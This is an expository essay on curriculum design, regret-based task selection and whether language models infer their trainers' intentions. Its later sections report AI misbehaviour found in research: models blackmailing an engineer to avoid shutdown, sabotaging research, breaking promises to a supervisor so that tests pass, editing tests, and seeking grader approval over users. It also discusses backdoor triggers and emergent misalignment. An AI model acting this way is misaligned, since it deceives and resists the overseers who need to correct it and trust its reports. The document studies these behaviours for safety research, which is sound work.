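The estimate fails if the mouse has never done well in a maze. Suppose the best possible score in a maze with ten keys is 2.5, but a mouse that wastes time on keys averages 1.0 and has never scored more than 1.2. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.2. The method would discard this maze in favour of ordinary ones where the mouse occasionally does very well. A mouse is unlikely to get a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates were biased against the mazes that would have corrected its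 habit of wasting time on keys. Making edited copies of mazes spread the error. To calculate the exact regret, the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each maze.

This problem extends beyond one maze. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that common approximations of regret do not correlate with actual regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate that does better, especially in larger environments.

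Researchers have since applied curricula of this kind to language models. *Frontier Learning* (2026) defines the regret of a reasoning problem as 1 minus the model's success rate if the model has solved the problem at least once, and as 0 if it hasn't. If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the problem's regret is 0.75. The zero is meant to exclude impossible problems, but it would also exclude a distinguishing problem that the model failed in every attempt because it pursued a proxy goal.

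### The reward has to be right where it matters

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct on the distinguishing tasks. This is a strong assumption, as they acknowledge, because those tasks are unusual and are the ones a trainer is most likely to have overlooked when writing the reward function. An adversary that found mazes full of lava would not help Alice, the engineer whose reward function gave lava an arbitrary score. If her function happened to reward lava, the adversary would select the mazes where a robot would lose the most points by avoiding it, and the robot would learn to seek it out.

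One remedy could be to treat the goal as uncertain in such cases and train the policy to act safely under that uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests a related extension for future work: minimising worst-case regret over different assumptions about how closely the stated reward tracks the true one.

The trainer must also be able to generate tasks that distinguish the two goals, usually in a simulator. If every task available before deployment fits both goals, choosing among them can't help. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, where the program detects that it is somewhere unfamiliar and requests instructions from an expert.

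### Apples, bananas and hidden conditions

Selecting tasks for high regret also changes how often the learner meets each kind of task, which is a problem when the right action depends on those frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the biased data as a drawback that comes with the benefits of curriculum learning.

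In one of their games, a program passes through a series of rooms and at the end has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one of the two is correct, and the program can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points when it is. The banana is correct the other 30% of the time and then earns 10. Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the banana is the better choice.

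When a regret-seeking curriculum sets which fruit is correct, the program's choice of fruit can go back and forth throughout training. A program that always eats the banana has regret only when the apple is correct, so the curriculum includes more of those tasks. Once the apple is correct in more than 10/13 (77%) of tasks, eating the apple earns more reward, and the program switches. Its regret is then highest when the banana is correct, so the curriculum shifts toward those tasks instead.

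Even a program that minimized its worst-case regret would choose badly. If it eats the apple with probability p, its expected regret is 3(1 − p) when the apple is correct and 10p when the banana is. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 3/13. The program would therefore eat the apple 23% of the time and earn an average of 2.79 points at the true frequencies, 0.21 less than it could.

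This doesn't contradict the second theorem, whose proof begins with a mouse that can see the whole maze. The program in the fruit game can't see which fruit is correct, so no policy has zero regret in both cases. For such environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which adds the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret at the true frequencies. In the fruit game these are 2.31 and 2.10 points, and the difference of 0.21 is exactly what the program loses.

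Unavoidable regret can also stall learning. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), once a program's regret on every task is at or below the lowest achievable bound, the adversary samples only tasks on which regret can't fall any further. Training then gives the program no incentive to improve on the other tasks, even if it could.

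Over-sampling a condition does no such harm when the learner can observe it. If a driver can see ice, practising mostly on icy roads doesn't make it slow down on dry ones, provided it has practised on both. If the ice is invisible, the driver has to rely on an estimate of how likely ice is, which it forms from its experience in training.

### Correcting the frequencies

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition. In the fruit game, Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but kept the apple correct 70% of the time. The program learned to prefer the banana and to get through more rooms than one trained on random tasks, which earned only about 1 point per game. The program trained on the unrestricted regret-seeking curriculum did worst.

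This simple correction gives up the chance to practise rare dangers. A car that meets ice only as often as real drivers do may never learn to handle a skid. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, a method that lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the car learns from each step. Before the car moves, a second simulator copies its position and speed, then redraws the invisible ice according to how likely ice would be on a real road, given everything the car has experienced on this one. The car learns from what happens in the second simulator. The car still skids more often than it would on real roads, but what it learns about the next stretch of road reflects the true odds of ice.

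They prove that if this training reaches its ideal end point, the policy does nearly as well on every kind of road as the best possible driver that knows the true frequency of ice but can't see it. In the experiment, a simulated racing car trained on tracks where, on average, about 6% of sections were icy and gave no grip. It then drove longer Formula 1 circuits that it had never seen. The table gives its average score.

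| Share of icy sections | Random tracks | Regret-seeking | Regret-seeking with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in reality (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did about as well as the simple correction under realistic conditions and better on icier tracks. Its lead over the other methods was statistically significant on tracks with at least 40% ice.

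The uncorrected curriculum failed by giving the car less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues had introduced the opposite problem, in which a car trains on too much ice and becomes too timid. A car can earn far more points on a dry track, so its mistakes there lose more points and produce higher regret. A trainer who assumes that a curriculum favouring high-regret tasks will concentrate on the dangerous ones may therefore be wrong about what the learner has practised.

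SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, and such simulators are common. It also requires knowing how often the hidden condition really occurs, which may be harder to find out. If the trainer underestimates how often roads freeze, the car will learn to drive too fast.

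## Do language models read their trainers' intentions from their training data?

Before a language model is trained on particular tasks, it has already learned from text about teachers, exams, con artists and AI developers. It could therefore in principle reason about why it was given those tasks, which a mouse trained in a maze can't do. The claim that models do this can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

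Suppose a restaurant owner trains a new waiter to recommend the most expensive wine at every table, and he later starts padding customers' bills. He is generalizing as if he had inferred that the owner wants money by any means, although he may never have thought about what she wants and may just have got used to overcharging. He represents her intention if he knows what she wants and would behave differently if he believed she wanted something else. Even then, he may care only about keeping his job. He has adopted her goal only if he would still pursue it when it no longer earned him anything.

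A language model's behaviour in new situations can show that it generalizes as if it had inferred its trainer's intention. To show that the model represents that intention, researchers have to find the information in its activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text), or change what it believes about the intention and see whether its behaviour changes. To show that the model has adopted the trainer's goal, they need evidence from cases where that goal conflicts with whatever else could explain the model's good behaviour.

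### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned several finished models, or trained them further, on a small dataset of answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to ordinary questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

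The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The teaching control is more informative because it shows that vulnerable code alone doesn't cause the effect. An assistant that slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program is probably hostile, whereas one that writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful. The models behaved as if they had inferred which kind of assistant was in the examples and then played that assistant everywhere.

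This doesn't show that the models drew any conclusion about the trainer. Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to predict the assistant's answers, and it can predict them better by shifting towards a character who would write them, without any beliefs about who assembled the dataset or why. The researchers didn't want a hostile model, so any model that inferred they did was wrong.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment from seemingly harmless data. They fine-tuned models on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also gave misaligned answers to other questions, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data. But a learner that reasoned carefully about its trainer would be unlikely to conclude that the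 trainer wanted it to be malicious because it was taught to like bad recorder music. A more likely explanation seems to be an association from pretraining, perhaps between odd tastes and contrarian characters.

### Changing the framing

Tan and colleagues' main experiments test whether the framing of training data can control what a model learns from it. Before fine-tuning, they add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that asks for the unwanted trait. After training, they remove the prompt and observe how the model behaves.

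In the simplest experiment, researchers rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, trained on these answers, learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated conversations. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. In another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

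The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. Each model still learned the narrow behaviour in its dataset but was far less misaligned elsewhere. Prompts that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no such effect, including one worded much like an effective prompt. They conclude that the teaching context in the earlier experiment worked the same way, as an accidental inoculation.

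One explanation is that the prompt stops a flawed program from being evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant it is learning to imitate is malicious. A malicious assistant would hide flaws in half of its programs, and an ordinary one in 1%. One flawed program then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%. But if the prompt orders the assistant to be malicious, and both kinds of assistant would obey, the flawed program is equally likely from either and the probability stays at 1%.

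Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, would have a similar effect even if the model did no reasoning about character. Fine-tuning pushes up the network's score for each word in the training data by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 99%, the push is only 0.01, so the model's general behaviour barely has to change. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the prompt makes the data less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour across all prompts.

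Both explanations predict that an example teaches little if the prompt already leads the model to expect it, so inoculation can't settle whether models infer intentions. But a further experiment shows that the prompt doesn't have to mention a trait or a purpose, because an arbitrary association from earlier training can be enough. The researchers first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals.

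The inoculated trait also remains in the model to some extent. With certain system prompts, including a short one about the code it writes, an inoculated model could still become broadly misaligned. It had apparently learned to show the trait only in some contexts.

These experiments trained models only to imitate written answers. Tan and colleagues cite two related projects from the same year. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation let small open models learn capabilities from flawed data without compromising their alignment, and Azarbal and colleagues found that a similar method could reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning.

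MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in environments from production training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this study among the work showing that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave in unrelated situations. They explain that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a different target from doing the task properly. An inoculation prompt, which permits the hack, partly prevents the wider misbehaviour by narrowing the difference between what the trainer asked for and what earned the reward. With the prompt, the model still practises the same cheating, but it doesn't practise defying its instructions.

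### What models know about their training

A model's activations contain some of the information it would need to reason about its curriculum. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode how recently training covered something, which means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. To extrapolate from a series of tasks, a learner would need this kind of record. But this finding doesn't show that the model uses the information, which could be a by-product of training. Recency alone also isn't enough to infer why the trainer chose the order.

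Models can also report on habits that nobody described to them. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. These models agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Tan and colleagues used this finding in their own test, which had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. They largely disarmed the trigger with a system prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without saying which. A model's ability to report on its own behaviour doesn't show that it can tell what its trainer wanted.

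The evidence that models represent what their graders reward is stronger. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When the developers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it score well.

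### Whose wishes does the model follow?

A model that knows what its grader wants may use that knowledge to infer what its developers want, or it may only be seeking the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Earning high rewards isn't enough to make a learner reward-seeking, since the dog in the slipper example could learn to earn biscuits without any idea of where they come from.

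Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader and the developers disagree doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In one such test, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

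Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, describing a fictional world in which a certain grader rewards a certain way of writing code. The documents never showed an AI model complying, so the models couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

Early attempts, with documents about one authority at a time, ran into a problem. If a model learns that graders like double quotation marks and starts to use them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. In another copy, it's the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

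gap = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when users prefer them)

The logit of a rate p is log[p / (1 − p)], which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched whom each version had learned to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the gaps matched for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version sided slightly with graders. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of the user version, because the original model already leaned towards graders.

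They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed roughly level. If later snapshots had merely been better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

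A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its assignment. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Snapshot of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
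|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

By the late snapshot, whether the model kept its promise depended largely on what it believed about the grader. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise to make them pass. The late snapshot was also more sensitive to the grader in a task with an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

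Of the experiments here, this one most clearly separates representing someone's wishes from adopting them. The model had information about both parties' wishes and acted on the grader's. But the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted approval for its own sake, because a model with some other goal might also satisfy graders to keep further training from changing that goal.

Training a model to exploit its graders also seems to make it more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests,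 so the models appear to have learned something broader than that trick.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the trend was weaker on some task sets than on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean the documents were badly tuned, since they had to revise theirs many times. But Olmo 3 may also not be a reward-seeker, which would mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

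### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A developer who rewards working code doesn't ask for thoughts about graders, yet such thoughts can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits of this kind with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s) / average of w

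Here s is the trait and w is the factor by which training makes an output more or less common. Their covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have a higher w. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not it is part of the reward function.

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts at coding tasks, and these attempts pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time. Suppose also that a round of training makes passing attempts twice as common relative to failing ones, so a passing attempt has a weight w of 2 and a failing attempt has a weight of 1. The average w is then 1.6 for attempts that consider the grader, 1.5 for the rest and 1.52 overall. The covariance between w and considering the grader is 0.016, so the share of attempts that consider the grader rises by 0.016/1.52, or about one percentage point. If the pass rates stayed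 the same, 30 such rounds would raise the share from 20% to 63%.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It describes in numbers which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words.

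### When variety favours the grader

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. To see why, suppose a model divides 10,000 attempts equally among its training environments. In 1% of attempts, it works out what the grader checks and does that. In the other 99%, it uses a habit specific to the environment, such as marking difficult tests as skipped. Assume that both approaches always succeed and that each success strengthens the approach used.

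With ten environments, there are 1,000 attempts in each. Training strengthens each local habit 990 times and thinking about the grader 100 times in total. With 1,000 environments, there are only ten attempts in each, so training strengthens each local habit about ten times. It still strengthens thinking about the grader 100 times, because that works in every environment. The two are strengthened equally at about 100 environments. If the model at first thought about the grader in only 0.1% of its attempts, they would be equal at about 1,000 environments.

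In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, enough diversity can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. This depends on transfer between environments. If a model that learned to consider the grader in coding tasks had to learn it again for office work, reward-seeking would be specific to each environment, like any other local habit.

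In the maze experiments, moving the cheese around taught the mice to look for it. Varied tasks discourage proxies that fail on some of them, such as "go to the corner", but they also favour any strategy that succeeds on every one. For a language model, that strategy could be doing what the user wants or doing what the grader rewards.

A task that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy cannot penalise a model that seeks reward competently, because that model's proxy is the score itself. A model that always correctly predicted what the grader rewards would have no regret on any task, so an adversary searching for tasks with regret would find none to train on. Where the grader makes mistakes, training favours seeking reward over the intended goal. A reward-seeker can still lose points by misjudging its grader, but correcting that error only makes it better at seeking reward.

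Better grading can at least remove the advantage that reward-seeking gets from the grader's mistakes. Inoculation may also help. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training strongly favours, but says it is far from certain that any of them will take hold, partly because inoculation prompts can help aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward. If the prompt permits passing the tests by any means, a model motivated only to follow instructions can exploit the tests too, so it earns no less reward than a model that would have exploited them without permission.

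### Cases and reasons

Even when a model hasn't learned to seek reward, the content of its training can strongly affect how it behaves in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes the problem to a gap in Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations, with almost no independent tool use. In the dilemmas, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

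The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced dilemmas similar to those in the tests and resisted the temptation to misbehave. Across the three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new answers to the same kind of dilemma with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and respect for human decisions, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant again chose well, but now tended to explain its choices in terms of its values. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. This procedure is nearly the reverse of inoculation, where the prompt is present in training and absent later, so the model doesn't learn to show the trait by default. Here the model trained without the prompt,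 so it had to learn to reason this way without instructions. Kutasov and colleagues also mention placing a ruthless system prompt before well-behaved answers, which they say reduces misbehaviour more. The surprise account would predict this, since good behaviour is less expected after such a prompt and the model has to change more to produce it.

In the most efficient dataset, the users faced the dilemmas, not the AI. They asked for advice on situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant answered carefully in line with the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. With 3 million tokens (words and word fragments), this dataset performed as well as the larger, 85-million-token set of dilemmas for the AI. It also led to better results in a broad automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the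 test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic also noted that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

This success came from the quality of the answers, not the advice format. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no special training. They take this to mean that the model learned ethical reasoning and not just correct choices.

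This fits the idea that a curriculum limits which goals training can distinguish. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone might be following a rule against blackmail, habitually doing nothing when a scenario looks like a trap, or respecting legitimate decisions. These motives lead to the same action but different explanations, so a model that learns to produce the explanation has fewer ways to generalize wrongly. However, the experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because the better answers differed from the others in more than the reasons they gave.

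Training on documents had a similar effect. In one experiment, a mixture of texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Variety also helped in this case. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the reinforcement learning conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools. This doesn't conflict with the prediction about reward-seeking, because the added variety filled a gap in the situations that training covered, and the tests measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, not whose approval the model sought. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

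Even after training on the constitution, the model could know the intended character without adopting it. It gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Answers about beliefs are weak evidence of how a model would act, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar split in its behaviour in an experiment. In a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

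## Should a learner read intentions into its curriculum?

The argument for reading intentions into a curriculum is that the trainer chooses tasks partly because of her goal, and the learner can model how she chooses. Her choices are therefore evidence about the goal. A literal learner ignores this evidence because its calculation leaves out P(T | g), the probability that she would choose tasks T given goal g.

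### Why a helpful person teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although neither is written into the rules.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1 point, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.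 She gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1. If the two values always add up to 1, making one of each is better whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 of a point (0.446 to 0.554). A person working alone would make one of each only if the values were exactly equal.

Simulations on a grid gave similar results. An expert who only collected reward went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly less regret after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

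In both cases, however, the robot could be a literal learner. The robot on the grid assumed that the human was only collecting reward. In the paperclip game, the robot makes 50 of each whether it takes "one of each" to mean exact indifference or a rough balance. The benefit came from the human's effort to teach, which the robot didn't have to recognise. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games in which the robot does interpret the human's actions as teaching, and the human gets more reward as a result. But they computed both players' policies together, so the robot's model of the human is bound to be right.

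In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained a teacher and a learner, both simulated robot arms, on 35 arrangements of three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is further off, and the goal is to have blue next to green. A naive teacher may push blue over to green, which could also mean that blue belongs next to red. A pedagogical teacher moves green away from red and over to blue. When two goals could be confused in this way, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

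The learner also came in two versions. The "pragmatic" one earned an extra reward whenever it could work out its goal from its own movements. The table gives the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% |
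| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% |

These gains are large, but they shrink with more data. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the share of goals inferred correctly ranged only from 75.3% to 84.7%. The gains are also weaker evidence for reading intentions than the word "pragmatic" suggests, because the learner has no model of the teacher, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge. The learner improved most with the naive teacher, who wasn't choosing demonstrations to be informative, so it can't have improved by working out why the teacher chose them. Ouyang and Frank's program is better evidence because it did model its teacher, but it had only three candidate rules to choose from.

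### Other reasons for setting a task

Trainers also choose tasks because they are cheap, safe, easy to obtain or suited to what the learner can already do. NVIDIA's developers removed tasks that their model had mastered, and Skinner's trainer began with turns because the pigeon wasn't yet pecking. These other reasons make the choice of tasks weaker evidence of the trainer's goal, though still informative.

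In the playroom with the red toys, a robot that expected a trainer teaching "box all toys" to include another colour nine times in ten was 91% confident in "box red toys" after three red ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that only red toys were within the trainer's reach. The probability of three red toys under "all toys" then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the robot's confidence falls to 1/1.37, or 73%. If the robot can see a blue toy beside the trainer's hand, its confidence can return to 91%. So a learner benefits from finding out what the trainer had to choose from.

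Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

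The error can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly believes she could have taken several shorter, safer ones. Her choice is the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot infers that she wants long walks through lava. In simulations with random lists, mistakes of this kind led to an average regret of 2.06. The average was 0.23 when the robot's list also wrongly included a best option but omitted nothing the person could really do. Typical cases were harmless, and a few disastrous ones raised the first average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards long lists. For a learner with a curriculum, that means including the dull or badly designed tasks the trainer might otherwise have had to set, as well as the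 ideal ones she might have set.

### What a missing task means

A task can be missing from a curriculum because the trainer thought it irrelevant, never thought of it, or considered it too dangerous to set. These explanations can support opposite conclusions about the same omission.

Suppose a robot's training included no lava, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to lava being harmless or deadly. If its trainer works with real robots, she might include lava half the time if it is harmless but only 5% of the time if it is deadly, because she would lose the robot. The absence of lava then raises the probability that it is deadly to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66%. If she works in a simulator, where no real robot is at risk, she might still include harmless lava half the time but deliberately include deadly lava 90% of the time. The absence of lava then lowers the probability that it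 is deadly to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If she never thought of lava, the probability stays at 50%.

People often fail to consider options that a robot would assume they had rejected. In another test by Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, since "goal" suggests the place to stop. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided both the lava and the goal. As a result, it badly misjudged what lava was worth.

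The maze whose cheese always lies in the corner is a different case. As with the slippers that always stood by the front door, a helpful trainer would have separated the two goals whichever one she wanted, so the missing mazes favour neither. (The cheese itself may favour one: a trainer who only cared about the corner had little reason to buy any.)

The gap does give the mouse evidence about how careful its trainer is. Suppose the mouse starts 80% sure that she is careful, and that a careful trainer would fail to separate the two goals 1% of the time and a careless one half the time. After a long run of mazes that don't separate them, the probability that she is careful is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.1), or 7%. The mouse should then also put less weight on anything it had inferred from other gaps in its training, because a trainer who overlooked the difference between the cheese and the corner may have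 overlooked water too.

Children seem to judge speakers in a similar way. According to *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, listeners assume that a speaker will be informative enough, and children use a speaker's informativeness to decide how much the speaker knows and how far to trust them.

### When the robot is wrong about the human

A learner often can't tell whether its trainer is careful, or whether she is teaching at all. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer. A literal human pursues her objective directly, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic human acts so as to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she does that. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal pair, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic pair, and U for the payoff that human and robot share. Then

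U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. This is an assumption, but a mild one, because the human only has to improve on her literal behaviour and may still be far from ideal.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help.

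Both middle pairings include the literal robot, so its payoff is at least as high as that of a pedagogic robot whose human isn't teaching, whether or not the literal robot's own human is teaching.

For example, suppose the robot that watches a person to learn whether grass is permitted starts out treating both possibilities as equally likely. A later short cut across the grass gains 8 points if grass is permitted and loses 2 if it is forbidden. When the person keeps to the pavement, the literal robot concludes that grass is forbidden with probability two thirds. The short cut is still worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 1.33 points on average, so the robot takes it. The pedagogic robot is certain that grass is forbidden and stays off.

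| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 3 | 4 |
| Literal human | 3 | 2 |

The pedagogic robot loses 2 points when the human isn't teaching because it mistakes her indifference for a prohibition. But by the table's figures, it still earns more on average if more than half of the people it meets are teaching. The theorem ranks the robots only by their worst case. Their average scores depend on how many people teach and how many points each mistake loses.

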